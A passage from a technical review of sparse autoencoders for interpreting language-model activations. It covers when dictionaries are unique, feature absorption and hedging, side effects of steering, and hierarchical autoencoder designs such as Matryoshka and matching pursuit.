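Mathematicians have studied an easier version of the problem, in which the dictionary is already known. The question is then whether an activation can be written as a sparse combination of its columns in more than one way. Let μ be the dictionary's *mutual coherence*, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. *Improved mutual coherence of some random overcomplete dictionaries for sparse repsentation* (2014) gives the classical condition. A code with K active entries is the sparsest one, and the only one that sparse, if

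K < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The proof is short. Suppose two different codes, each with at most K active entries, produce the same activation. Their difference v has s nonzero entries, where s is at most 2K, and the columns weighted by v sum to zero. Let vᵢ be the largest entry in absolute value. Taking the dot product of the sum with column i shows that the other s − 1 entries must cancel vᵢ, and each can contribute at most μ|vᵢ|. Hence

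|vᵢ| ≤ (s − 1)μ|vᵢ|, so s ≥ 1 + 1/μ

If 2K is smaller than 1 + 1/μ, no two different K-sparse codes can produce the same vector. The dictionary's *spark* is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *New results on sparse representations in unions of orthonormal bases* (2024) credits Donoho and Elad with the general lower bound on the spark.

When μ is 0.1, the condition is K < 5.5, so up to five entries may be active. When μ is 0.75, the cosine used earlier for animal and bird, the condition is K < 1.17, so only one may be active. Replacing the bird vector with the remainder, which is perpendicular to the animal vector, removes that overlap. If no other cosine exceeds 0.1, up to five entries may be active again, but representing a bird now takes two of them.

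This bound covers the worst case. *Improved Sparsity Thresholds Through Dictionary Splitting* (2009) points out that two dictionaries can have the same coherence even if every pair of vectors overlaps that much in one and only a single pair does in the other. A dictionary that contains only the animal and bird vectors has a coherence of 0.75, yet every mixture of the two has exactly one code because the vectors are not parallel. The exact condition is that K must be less than half the spark, but computing the spark of a large dictionary is usually impractical.

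According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), when a dictionary has many more columns than dimensions, the coherence bound can guarantee uniqueness for at most about √n/2 active entries in n dimensions. For activations with 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma-2B, that limit is about 23. Most of the autoencoders described so far have a higher L0, so this bound can't establish that their codes are unique, although they may be.

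A researcher can't determine which dictionary is right from the uniqueness of its codes. Suppose we subtract the animal component from the bird vector and keep the remainder. The animal vector and this remainder span the same plane as the animal and bird vectors, and each pair gives unique codes.

### When the dictionary itself is unique

An autoencoder has to learn the dictionary and the codes together. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) treat this as a question of *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data would leave only one explanation. Suppose each activation is Gc, where G is a matrix and the concept values c are independent standard Gaussians. The distribution of activations then depends only on GGᵀ, so rotating the concepts before applying G leaves it unchanged, and no amount of data could reveal the original concepts.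 A uniqueness theorem has to exclude such alternatives by assumption, and for dictionaries the main assumption is sparsity.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a strong theorem of this kind. They assume that every activation is exactly Az, where A has M columns of length 1 and z has at most K active entries, none of them negative. Two further conditions apply:

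- *No near-cancellation.* For some fixed γ > 0, every v with at most 2K nonzero entries satisfies ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖. For two columns with cosine c, the smallest possible ratio is √(1 − c), or 0.5 at a cosine of 0.75. Considerable overlap is therefore allowed, but 20 features in one plane are not.
- *Richness.* Every set of K features must occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary enough not to fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces.

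A dictionary that avoids near-cancellation and reproduces every activation exactly must be A with its columns reordered if it has the same size and the same maximum number of active entries. No dictionary that meets the first two conditions can use fewer active entries, and one with fewer columns needs at least 2K of them on some input. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person needs a second word, "nosidewalk". The theorem does not cover dictionaries with more than M columns and at least K active entries, so it does not guarantee a unique result for an autoencoder that is too large.

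Correlated concepts can still satisfy the richness condition. Beards and neckties, for example, may nearly always occur together, as long as each sometimes occurs without the other. Leask and colleagues' colours fail the condition because no input has two of them. Animal and bird also fail it, because no input contains a bird without an animal, so the theorem does not cover the kind of pair that causes absorption.

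For those, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result about when latents fire. Let a be the animal direction and r the direction specific to birds, with strengths x and y. For any number λ,

xa + yr = (x + λy)a + y(r − λa)

If λ is zero or positive, both latents fire on the same inputs as before, but the bird latent's column changes with λ. When a and r are perpendicular unit vectors, setting λ = 1 changes the cosine between the two columns from 0 to −0.71. The activations can therefore be enough to detect when a bird is present but not to recover the bird direction. Steering along the altered column would also make the text less about animals.

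Setting λ = −1 gives the absorbed dictionary, in which the animal latent's value is x − y. Peng and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that a child feature can be much stronger than its parent, in which case x − y would be negative. The features in Chanin and colleagues' first toy experiment had equal strengths, so they did not satisfy this assumption. The prediction that the animal latent will fire on birds depends on the assumption, but nobody has shown whether "bird" and "animal" satisfy it in a language model.

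A further theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every feature. It guarantees recovery of features that are common enough compared with the total frequency of all features outside the m most common, where m is the dictionary's size. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features guaranteed grows only as √m. For 16,384 latents, that is 128 times an unspecified constant. In simulations, autoencoders recovered many more. The theorem also assumes that training has worked, meaning that the loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that L0 is right, meaning that the dictionary is allowed exactly K active entries.

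### Testing for stable features

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google and one from Nvidia, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the columns in the 4,096-column dictionary matched a column in every larger dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their columns. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

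These results are evidence against the view that dictionaries are arbitrary, but they do not show that most of a large dictionary is stable. The 70% of 4,096 latents that persisted equal only about 2% of the largest dictionary's size, and they tended to be the common ones. Latents could also persist because the loss favours the same compound at every dictionary size.

Tests with labelled hierarchies are more informative on that point. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that matched word prefixes, places and species, and average accuracy at every level was highest in the two largest dictionaries. In some cases a parent disappeared at intermediate sizes and then returned. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix on which the best latent for "a" fired:

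| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain that a single latent first mixes the parent feature with its children, as in hedging, and the children's latents then take over the parent's direction, as in absorption. They argue that once the dictionary is large enough to represent every feature, the parent can have its own latent again.

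However, the number of active latents also rose, from 32 in the smaller dictionaries to 128 in the largest. The dip disappeared when the small dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest. The parent was probably missing because too few latents could be active, not because the dictionary was the wrong size. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's warning about low L0. It is harder to reconcile with the Gemma-2-2B results, in which wider dictionaries had more absorption, but those came from the model's intermediate activations, which Peng and colleagues have not yet tested.

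### Features that shrink or vanish

Even a correct dictionary does not guarantee correct readings. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse an autoencoder with no biases or penalty that uses the same vectors for its encoder and decoder. Its input is a sum of independent features whose directions are perpendicular or point partly away from each other. For certain regular arrangements, they prove that the features' own directions minimise the loss. The latent values can still be badly wrong, as in their two examples with three features in two dimensions:

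| Feature directions | True strengths | Latent values |
|---|---|---|
| The last two are opposites, and the first is perpendicular to both | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |
| All three are 120° apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

Cui and colleagues call these effects *feature shrinking* and *feature vanishing*. In the first example, strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced exactly the same input, so no method could recover the true strengths from that input.

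In the 120° example, by contrast, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 reproduce the activation perfectly, so a search for the best code would have detected the second feature, which the autoencoder missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe this kind of gap between a shared encoder, which treats every input the same way, and a separate search for each input. If the encoder is too simple, better training of the dictionary cannot close the gap.

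Neither effect occurs when only one feature is active at a time. Cui and colleagues prove that, as features become extremely rare, the correct dictionary minimises the loss, and that it is the only minimiser if there are exactly as many latents as features. The concepts animal and bird do not fit these assumptions, because a bird always activates both features and their directions overlap positively in Gemma's word vectors.

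In language models, a slight change to the text can change whole sets of active latents. Bolik and colleagues put nouns into the sentence "This is a …" and added up to five compatible adjectives. They recorded which latents were active on the noun, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Typically, 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents became inactive. If "yellow" only added another feature to the sum of features, the latents for "shovel" should have stayed active, as they did when the researchers trained wide enough autoencoders on artificial data.

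Differences between seeds cannot explain the losses, because each comparison used a single trained autoencoder. Bolik and colleagues argue that interference between overlapping directions is too weak to cause so many losses. Absorption could explain some of them, but Matryoshka autoencoders, which are meant to reduce absorption, showed similar trends.

In the middle layers of the smallest model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. About 80% of these had encoder scores near zero, rather than strongly negative, when they turned off on the noun. The model may have used their information earlier and then stopped representing it at the noun. In that case, the representation of "yellow shovel" at that layer is not the sum of those for "yellow" and "shovel", and latents would turn off even with a perfect dictionary and encoder.

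## Four text concepts with correlations set by the experimenter

According to Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem, two strongly correlated concepts can still be recovered as long as each sometimes occurs without the other. Testing this in a language model requires text in which every concept is labeled and the experimenter sets how often two concepts occur together. Mueller, Lee and colleagues generated such text from a grammar in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. Probes could tell the concepts apart, and so could single latents, though less reliably. But steering with the latent for one concept often changed several unrelated concepts, even when the concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the autoencoder's training data.

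### Sentences from a grammar

The grammar built each sentence from random choices of template and words. Every sentence had a label for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The event was explained in the recent report" is labeled passive, past, neutral and news. There were 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

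By default the four concepts were independent. To correlate science with positive sentiment, the researchers oversampled positive sentences about science until the correlation reached a chosen value, up to 1. If each property occurred in a quarter of the sentences, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that about 63% of science sentences were positive, and 0.9 would mean about 93%. In a second series they correlated the past tense with the passive voice. The concepts in the test sentences were always uncorrelated.

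These settings affected only the probes and autoencoders. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, had already been trained on ordinary text, with whatever correlations it contains, and their weights stayed fixed.

Mueller and colleagues trained a logistic-regression probe for each concept value and compared the probes with four kinds of autoencoder. Two were the common ReLU and TopK designs. The third, SpADE, comes from *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) and has latents that respond to an activation's distance from learned points. The fourth was the sparse shift autoencoder, which was designed for correlated concepts.

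### Learning from differences

A sparse shift autoencoder reconstructs the difference between the activations of two texts. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with descriptions of two picture frames, one "pretty pink round matte" and the other "ugly grey round metallic". Each description involves five concepts, only three of which differ between the two. The encoder and decoder are linear maps with added constants, and there is no ReLU because a concept can decrease as well as increase. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average sum of absolute latent values below a limit.

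Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that an ideal version of this training, which limits the number of active latents directly, recovers the directions of all concepts that vary between texts, up to order and scale. The theorem requires that the activations are linear in the concepts, that the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent, that the changes vary continuously in size, and that no two concepts always change together.

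A small case shows how differences can rule out a wrong dictionary. Let u and v be the directions for science and positive sentiment, and let s and p be the changes in the two concepts. The difference in activations is

su + pv = (s − p)u + p(u + v)

The right-hand side uses the columns u and u + v, as an absorbed dictionary would. When only sentiment changes, it needs two active latents, while the left-hand side needs one. In the other cases it needs no fewer than the left-hand side, unless s and p are equal. A sparsity limit therefore favours the true directions, as long as some pairs of texts differ in sentiment alone.

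### Scoring detection

The main score for detection was the *mean correlation coefficient*. For each concept value, the researchers found the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with the label across the test sentences, then averaged these correlations. A score of 1 means every value has a latent whose activity correlates perfectly with its label. For the probes, they used the probe's output in place of a latent's activity.

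This score would mislead on correlated test data. If every science sentence were positive and every other sentence negative, a sentiment latent would get a perfect score for science. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that the score can approach 1 for a thoroughly mixed representation when the test concepts are highly correlated. The uncorrelated test sentences avoid that problem, but a mixed latent can still score fairly high. A latent that responded equally to science and positive sentiment would have a correlation of about 0.7 with each, if the two varied independently and by the same amount.

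Two further scores describe how concepts and latents match up. They come from a framework extended by Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*. A classifier predicts each concept from all the latents, and the researchers measure how much each latent contributes to each prediction. *Disentanglement* is high if a latent matters for only one concept:

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ

Here Pᵢⱼ is the share of latent i's importance that goes to concept j, and K is the number of concepts. With four concepts, a latent scores 1 if it matters for only one, 0.5 if it matters equally for two, and 0 if it matters equally for all four.

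*Completeness* is high if a concept depends on only one latent. The formula is the same, but each share is now one latent's share in predicting the concept, and the base of the logarithm is the number of latents. In a dictionary of 10,000 latents, a concept that depended equally on ten of them would score 0.75, and one that depended equally on a hundred would score 0.5.

### Detection as the correlation rises

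Probes had the highest mean correlation coefficients, usually by a wide margin, until the training correlation reached about 0.9. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concepts to look for, which is consistent with AxBench, a larger benchmark. TopK and sparse shift autoencoders did best among the unsupervised methods. Public autoencoders trained on ordinary text, such as Gemma Scope, did about as well as the best ones trained on the grammar's sentences, and they detected the past tense much better.

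The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined, as did SpADE's. Low noise probably explains why the probes' scores didn't decline at lower correlations, since on uncorrelated data the probes classified their own concepts almost perfectly and were at chance on the others. At a correlation of 1, no labelled example distinguishes the two concepts, so a probe cannot learn to separate them.

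The sparse shift autoencoders' scores stayed level even at a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues say that the theory predicts this, but the theorem does not apply to concepts that always change together, as science and positive sentiment do when they always occur together. The comparison with the other designs is also uneven, because the sparse shift autoencoders used activations from the models' last layer and the others used the middle layer.

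Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues had earlier reported a large advantage on correlated concepts. The table gives their mean correlation coefficients for Gemma-2-2B's last layer:

| Data | Sparse shift | Gemma Scope | TopK | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that differ in language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
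| Refusal of requests | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

In the correlated data, each pair of words differed in only one concept. Such pairs separate the two concepts almost as well as labels would, but large text collections don't come arranged in such pairs. On the more realistic data for sycophancy and refusal, the probes were far ahead.

### One concept per latent, many latents per concept

All the autoencoders had high disentanglement (a typical latent was informative about one concept) and low completeness (each concept was spread over many latents). Classifiers restricted to a few latents confirmed the spread. Their scores levelled off at about ten latents for most autoencoder designs and were still rising beyond that for ReLU autoencoders.

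This spread may be harmless splitting. The grammar expresses "science" through many words, such as "scientist" and "theory", and a dictionary could reasonably have a latent for each. It could also include absorption, which these scores do not distinguish from splitting. Either way, a researcher who picks the single best latent for science gets only part of the concept.

The high disentanglement score is weaker evidence than it looks. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues calculated the score for artificial representations that mixed all the underlying variables linearly. It was about 0.42 when there were 1.5 times as many latents as variables and about 0.80 when there were ten times as many, although the variables were still mixed. Dictionaries for language models have thousands of latents, so we should expect a high score when only four concepts are tested.

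### Steering one concept at a time

For the steering test, the researchers took the latent that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. They left the autoencoder's reconstruction error in place. Probes on the final layer then measured the change in the log odds of every concept value.

Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j when the researchers steer with the latent for value i. Two ratios compare the intended effect with the side effects:

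selectivity of latent i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

The sums leave out all values of the target's own concept, because steering towards science should make news less likely. Selectivity is high if a latent changes little besides its target. Independence is high if the latents for other concepts leave the target alone. At a score of 1, the intended effect is as large as all the side effects put together, and there is no upper limit. The average scores were:

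| Autoencoder | Training correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

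Every average is below 1, so the side effects together usually exceeded the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.29, they total about 3.4 times the intended effect. That total covers seven to nine concept values, so a single side effect is typically a little under half as large as the intended effect. The total also counts some changes twice, since a shift from active to passive changes the log odds of both. A few concepts did much better than average. The highest selectivity for any latent was 1.29, and the highest independence for any concept value was 1.67.

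Mueller and colleagues expected good selectivity because the latents looked so specific as detectors. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the detection scores do not measure the dictionary columns, which steering uses. Another is that the latents that detect a concept in the input may not be the ones that control it in the output. The researchers tested this second explanation by choosing latents for their estimated effect on the output. The effects became larger, but selectivity was slightly lower.

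Raising the training correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased six of the twelve averages and lowered the other six. Correlation in the autoencoder's data is therefore not the main source of the side effects, although a change confined to science and positive sentiment would barely affect an average over all concepts. The language models themselves may be a source. Scientific prose often uses the passive voice, and a model that learned this could shift towards the passive when steered towards science, even if the autoencoder's training data were carefully balanced.

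### Effects that add up without being independent

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once, one for science and one for positive sentiment, at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times their maximum values. They predicted the joint effect by adding the effects of steering with each latent separately. The predictions explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the measured effects, for every design in the table and at both training correlations. The researchers call such latents *disjoint*. Disjoint latents can still have side effects, as an invented example shows:

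| Steering | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science latent alone | +4 | +2 |
| Sentiment latent alone | +1 | +3 |
| Both, predicted by addition | +5 | +5 |
| Both, measured | +5 | +5 |

Adding the two latents' individual effects predicts their joint effect exactly, but each latent also changes the other's concept. The science latent's selectivity is 4/2 = 2, and the sentiment latent's is 3/1 = 3. Independent control would require both side effects, +2 and +1, to be zero. Addition works whenever the layers after the edit respond roughly linearly, whatever the individual effects are. In a linear system, even two latents with identical dictionary columns would pass the addition test, so passing it does not show that the latents act on separate parts of the activation space.

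Additivity is almost automatic for the sparse shift autoencoders, because their latents and the probes that measure the effects are both at the last layer. A linear probe's score for the sum of two edits is the sum of its scores for each. The result is more informative for the ReLU and TopK autoencoders, whose edits pass through half of the model before reaching the probes.

Someone who knows the additive side effects can cancel them. In the example, multiplying the science latent's original steering strength by 1.5 and the sentiment latent's by −1 changes science by 6 − 1 = 5 and sentiment by 3 − 3 = 0. Mueller and colleagues did not try this. It would require measuring the side effects in advance, and they would have to stay the same from one prompt to the next.

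In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single latents in Gemma-2-2B and recorded how the scores of the possible next tokens changed across many prompts. A latent's effects rarely followed one consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling which country a city is in more often had structured effects, though these usually spanned several directions. Latents involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt had mostly scattered effects. A correction worked out on one set of prompts could therefore fail on another.

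### Side effects in generated text

The selectivity scores depend on probes that the researchers validated on ordinary activations. Setting a latent to five times its maximum can push activations far outside that range, where a probe's output may change without any change in the text. Mueller and colleagues give only a few samples of generated text, which are suggestive at best. When they steered Gemma towards science, it continued "Once upon a time" with a girl who had congenital heart disease. With an autoencoder trained at a correlation of 1, the girl was also "brave", which may reflect the positive sentiment.

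Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with differences in means, and a separate language model rated the resulting text for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007. Side effects are therefore not limited to autoencoders, small models or probes. However, some were to be expected, because many of these behaviours are related, unlike tense and domain. A single contrast between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation.

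The cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these side effects, so two behaviours with nearly perpendicular vectors can still interfere. It predicted them poorly partly because cosine similarity is symmetric and the effects were not. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the text disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The two effects had opposite signs like this in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

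### Differences between parent and child

None of the grammar's four concepts implies another, so the experiment doesn't cover pairs like animal and bird. The theorem for sparse shift autoencoders requires that the two concepts don't always change together and that the changes vary continuously in size. Animal and bird meet the first requirement, since "dog" and "owl" differ only in the child concept (bird), and "spoon" and "dog" only in the parent (animal). They may not meet the second. If parent and child always have the same strength when present, the case s = p is common, and the absorbed dictionary then needs only one latent for the difference between "spoon" and "owl".

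The frequencies from Chanin and colleagues' first toy experiment, in which the parent occurred alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%, show how this would work out for random pairs:

| The two inputs | Share of pairs | Active latents, clean dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept / parent alone | 30% | 1 | 1 |
| Neither concept / parent and child | 7.5% | 2 | 1 |
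| Parent alone / parent and child | 2% | 1 | 2 |

The clean dictionary uses 0.47 latents per pair on average and the absorbed one 0.415, so absorption would still be sparser. Pairing each owl mostly with other animals would make the clean dictionary sparser, but choosing such pairs requires knowing the hierarchy beforehand.

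## Dictionaries designed for hierarchies

Researchers can redesign the autoencoder so that a parent latent keeps firing when its child is present. Three designs attempt this without labels or selected pairs of texts. Matryoshka autoencoders train the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. Hierarchical autoencoders give each parent latent its own small dictionary of children. Matching-pursuit autoencoders choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution and choose the next based on what remains. Their designers all reported less absorption, though for matching pursuit only on artificial data. A 2026 comparison on images was less favourable to all three.

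### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and choose a series of increasing sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the whole dictionary. For each size m, the decoder produces a reconstruction ĥₘ from the first m latents alone. The loss adds up the errors:

loss = ‖h − ĥₘ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥₘ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥₘₙ‖²

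A latent near the front contributes to all of these reconstructions, so training tends to place general concepts there and specific ones further back.

If "animal" is in the first group and "bird" is in a later one, the first group must reconstruct the activation for a text about an owl without the bird latent, so its error is larger when the animal latent does not fire. In the first absorption experiment, the parent appeared alone in 20% of inputs and with the child in 5%. At these frequencies, an inner dictionary containing only the parent latent has an average squared error of 0.05 when that latent fires on birds and 0.10 when it does not. Absorption still reduces the sparsity penalty, by about 0.08λ if the penalty applies to both dictionaries. Ignoring shrinkage, the dictionary without absorption has the lower loss unless λ exceeds about 0.6.

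Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on an artificial tree of features in 20 dimensions. A standard autoencoder's parent latents switched off when a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka autoencoder's stayed on and its columns closely matched the true directions. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a standard dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the female-words latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue", and a general female-words latent that still fired on both names.

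The largest test used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 65,536 latents, with inner dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

The small loss in reconstruction is expected because a parent latent that stays on counts toward the limit on active latents. In a similar dictionary of 36,864 latents, the first 2,304 accounted for about 22 of the 32 latents active on an average input. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from those of other designs. A language model rated 1,000 Matryoshka latents about as interpretable as BatchTopK latents. Training took about 50% longer. On models trained to play chess, however, the Matryoshka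 design had no clear advantage.

The Matryoshka columns also overlapped less. A meta-SAE, which breaks dictionary columns into parts, explained 42% of their variance, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. Bussmann and colleagues take this as a sign of better disentanglement, and *Tree SAE* likewise treats high cosines between columns as evidence that latents combine several concepts. That interpretation depends on which directions are correct. If "bird" is the animal vector plus a remainder, a dictionary with less overlap has probably learned the remainder ("a bird rather than another animal") instead of the full bird vector. This makes the parent latent a better detector but does not show which of the two vectors the model uses.

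Nesting also does not guarantee a unique dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the same useful latents may not reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Hedging in the inner dictionaries

An inner dictionary is a narrow autoencoder, and narrow autoencoders mix correlated features, which is called hedging. In their paper on hedging, Chanin and colleagues therefore conclude that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. For example, the full dictionary has a bird latent, but the inner dictionary cannot use it, so its animal latent still includes some of the bird direction.

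Chanin and colleagues propose weighting each dictionary's error so that the opposite effects of hedging and absorption on the parent's encoder row cancel out.

A simple model shows how a weight limits the hedging. Take two latents with perpendicular columns, the same vectors in encoder and decoder, and no sparsity penalty. Let β be the weight on the inner dictionary's error, with a weight of 1 on the full dictionary's. As before, p is the probability of the parent alone and q the probability of both features. The angle θ between the parent's column and its true direction then satisfies

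tan 2θ = 2βq / ((1 + β)p)

With p = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the child's weight in the parent latent, relative to the parent's own, is:

| Weight β on the inner dictionary | Child's share in the parent latent |
|---|---|
| Inner dictionary only | 0.24 |
| 1 (ordinary Matryoshka) | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0 (standard autoencoder) | 0 |

Lowering β looks harmless here only because the model has no sparsity penalty. With one, absorption returns as β approaches 0.

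In an experiment with one parent and three children, Chanin and colleagues found hedging when the inner dictionary trained by itself and absorption when β was 0. At β = 0.25 the dictionary was nearly perfect. They started training from the correct dictionary, so the experiment shows that the solution is roughly stable but doesn't show that training would find it. Hedging and absorption cancel only in the encoder. Absorption leaves the parent's decoder column unchanged, so it cannot remove what hedging added there.

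The three children in that experiment were equally common. When Chanin and colleagues instead gave them probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50% when the parent was present, no single weight worked for all three. At the best value, about 0.17, the parent latent still contained a little of the most common child, and the rarest slightly suppressed it. They suggest that giving each latent its own weight might work better.

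On Gemma-2-2B, they trained dictionaries with five nested sizes, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and set each dictionary's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger one's. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, worked best for detecting concepts with a single latent and for avoiding splitting, and absorption remained low. Higher multiples improved spurious correlation removal, a score that Chanin's later audit found unreliable. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried reducing the weight on smaller dictionaries, in proportion to the number of latents each one added. This preserved the language model's predictions better but increased absorption.

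### A small dictionary for each parent

Matryoshka training leaves it to researchers to work out which latents are parents and which are their children. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues build the relationship into the architecture in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Their starting point is the geometry from Gemma's word vectors, in which a child is its parent plus a remainder. The reconstruction has the same form:

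ĥ = Σⱼ [ zⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ Sⱼ(Vⱼh) ]

The sum runs over the 32 active parent latents. Each contributes its value zⱼ times its column dⱼ, as in an ordinary autoencoder. For each parent, the matrix Vⱼ also maps the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, where a small autoencoder Sⱼ with 16 or 64 children keeps only the strongest child. Uⱼ then maps the result back. For a text about an owl, the animal latent would add the animal vector, and its child dictionary would add the part specific to birds.

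A child dictionary runs only if its parent is active, so a bird child cannot fire while its animal parent is silent. The loss has a second term that trains the parents to be useful by themselves:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.1‖h − ĥₚ‖² + small penalties

where ĥₚ is the reconstruction from the parents alone. This term has the same purpose as the inner dictionaries in Matryoshka training, but a tenth of the weight.

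Absorption can still occur in this architecture. "Bird" could have its own parent latent alongside "animal" and absorb from it. A child's contribution can also include some of its parent's direction, which makes the parent fire more weakly than it should. Because a parent latent always activates one child, the only clean way to represent an animal of unspecified kind is to give the child a value near zero.

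Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, using Wikipedia articles in many languages. It reconstructed activations better than TopK autoencoders at every size they tested, and one version matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times the computation. However, 32 parents with one child each make 64 active latents, so part of this improvement may come from the extra latents rather than the hierarchy.

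First-letter absorption was lower than in the standard autoencoder and rose more slowly with width. The dictionaries were also less redundant across languages. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token. The English and French sets differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the standard autoencoder.

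The evidence for meaningful hierarchies consists of examples, because Muchane and colleagues consider automatic interpretability scores misleading for abstract concepts. In their examples, a parent feature for marriage has child features for engagement and divorce, and "Stanford" is a child of "Bay Area". Both pairings are sensible, but Stanford is a place in the Bay Area, not a kind of Bay Area. The architecture requires only that the parent be active whenever the child is, so it can learn parts and associations as readily as kinds.

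### Subtracting one direction at a time

The third design changes the encoder. A standard encoder scores all the latents at once, so overlapping columns compete for the same part of the activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replace it with matching pursuit, an established algorithm from signal processing:

1. Start with the remainder r = h − μ, where μ is the decoder's constant.
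2. Find the dictionary column d that has the largest dot product with r.
3. Set that latent's value to z = d·r and subtract zd from r.
4. Repeat with the new r for a fixed number of steps or until little remains.

Training minimises the reconstruction error. The new remainder, r − zd, is perpendicular to d, the column just chosen, because d has length 1 and so d·(r − zd) = z − z = 0. Costa and colleagues expect this to suit a hierarchy in which parents are perpendicular to their children's remainders, whatever the angles between siblings.

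The animal and bird vectors from the earlier example, with lengths 6 and 8, show when this works. The remainder between them has length 5.3. If the dictionary has one column for the animal direction and one for the remainder, the algorithm picks the animal column first, with a value of 6, and then the remainder, with a value of 5.3, so both latents fire. If the dictionary has a column for the full bird direction instead of the remainder, the algorithm picks that column first because its dot product with the activation is 8. Nothing remains after that, so the animal latent never fires.

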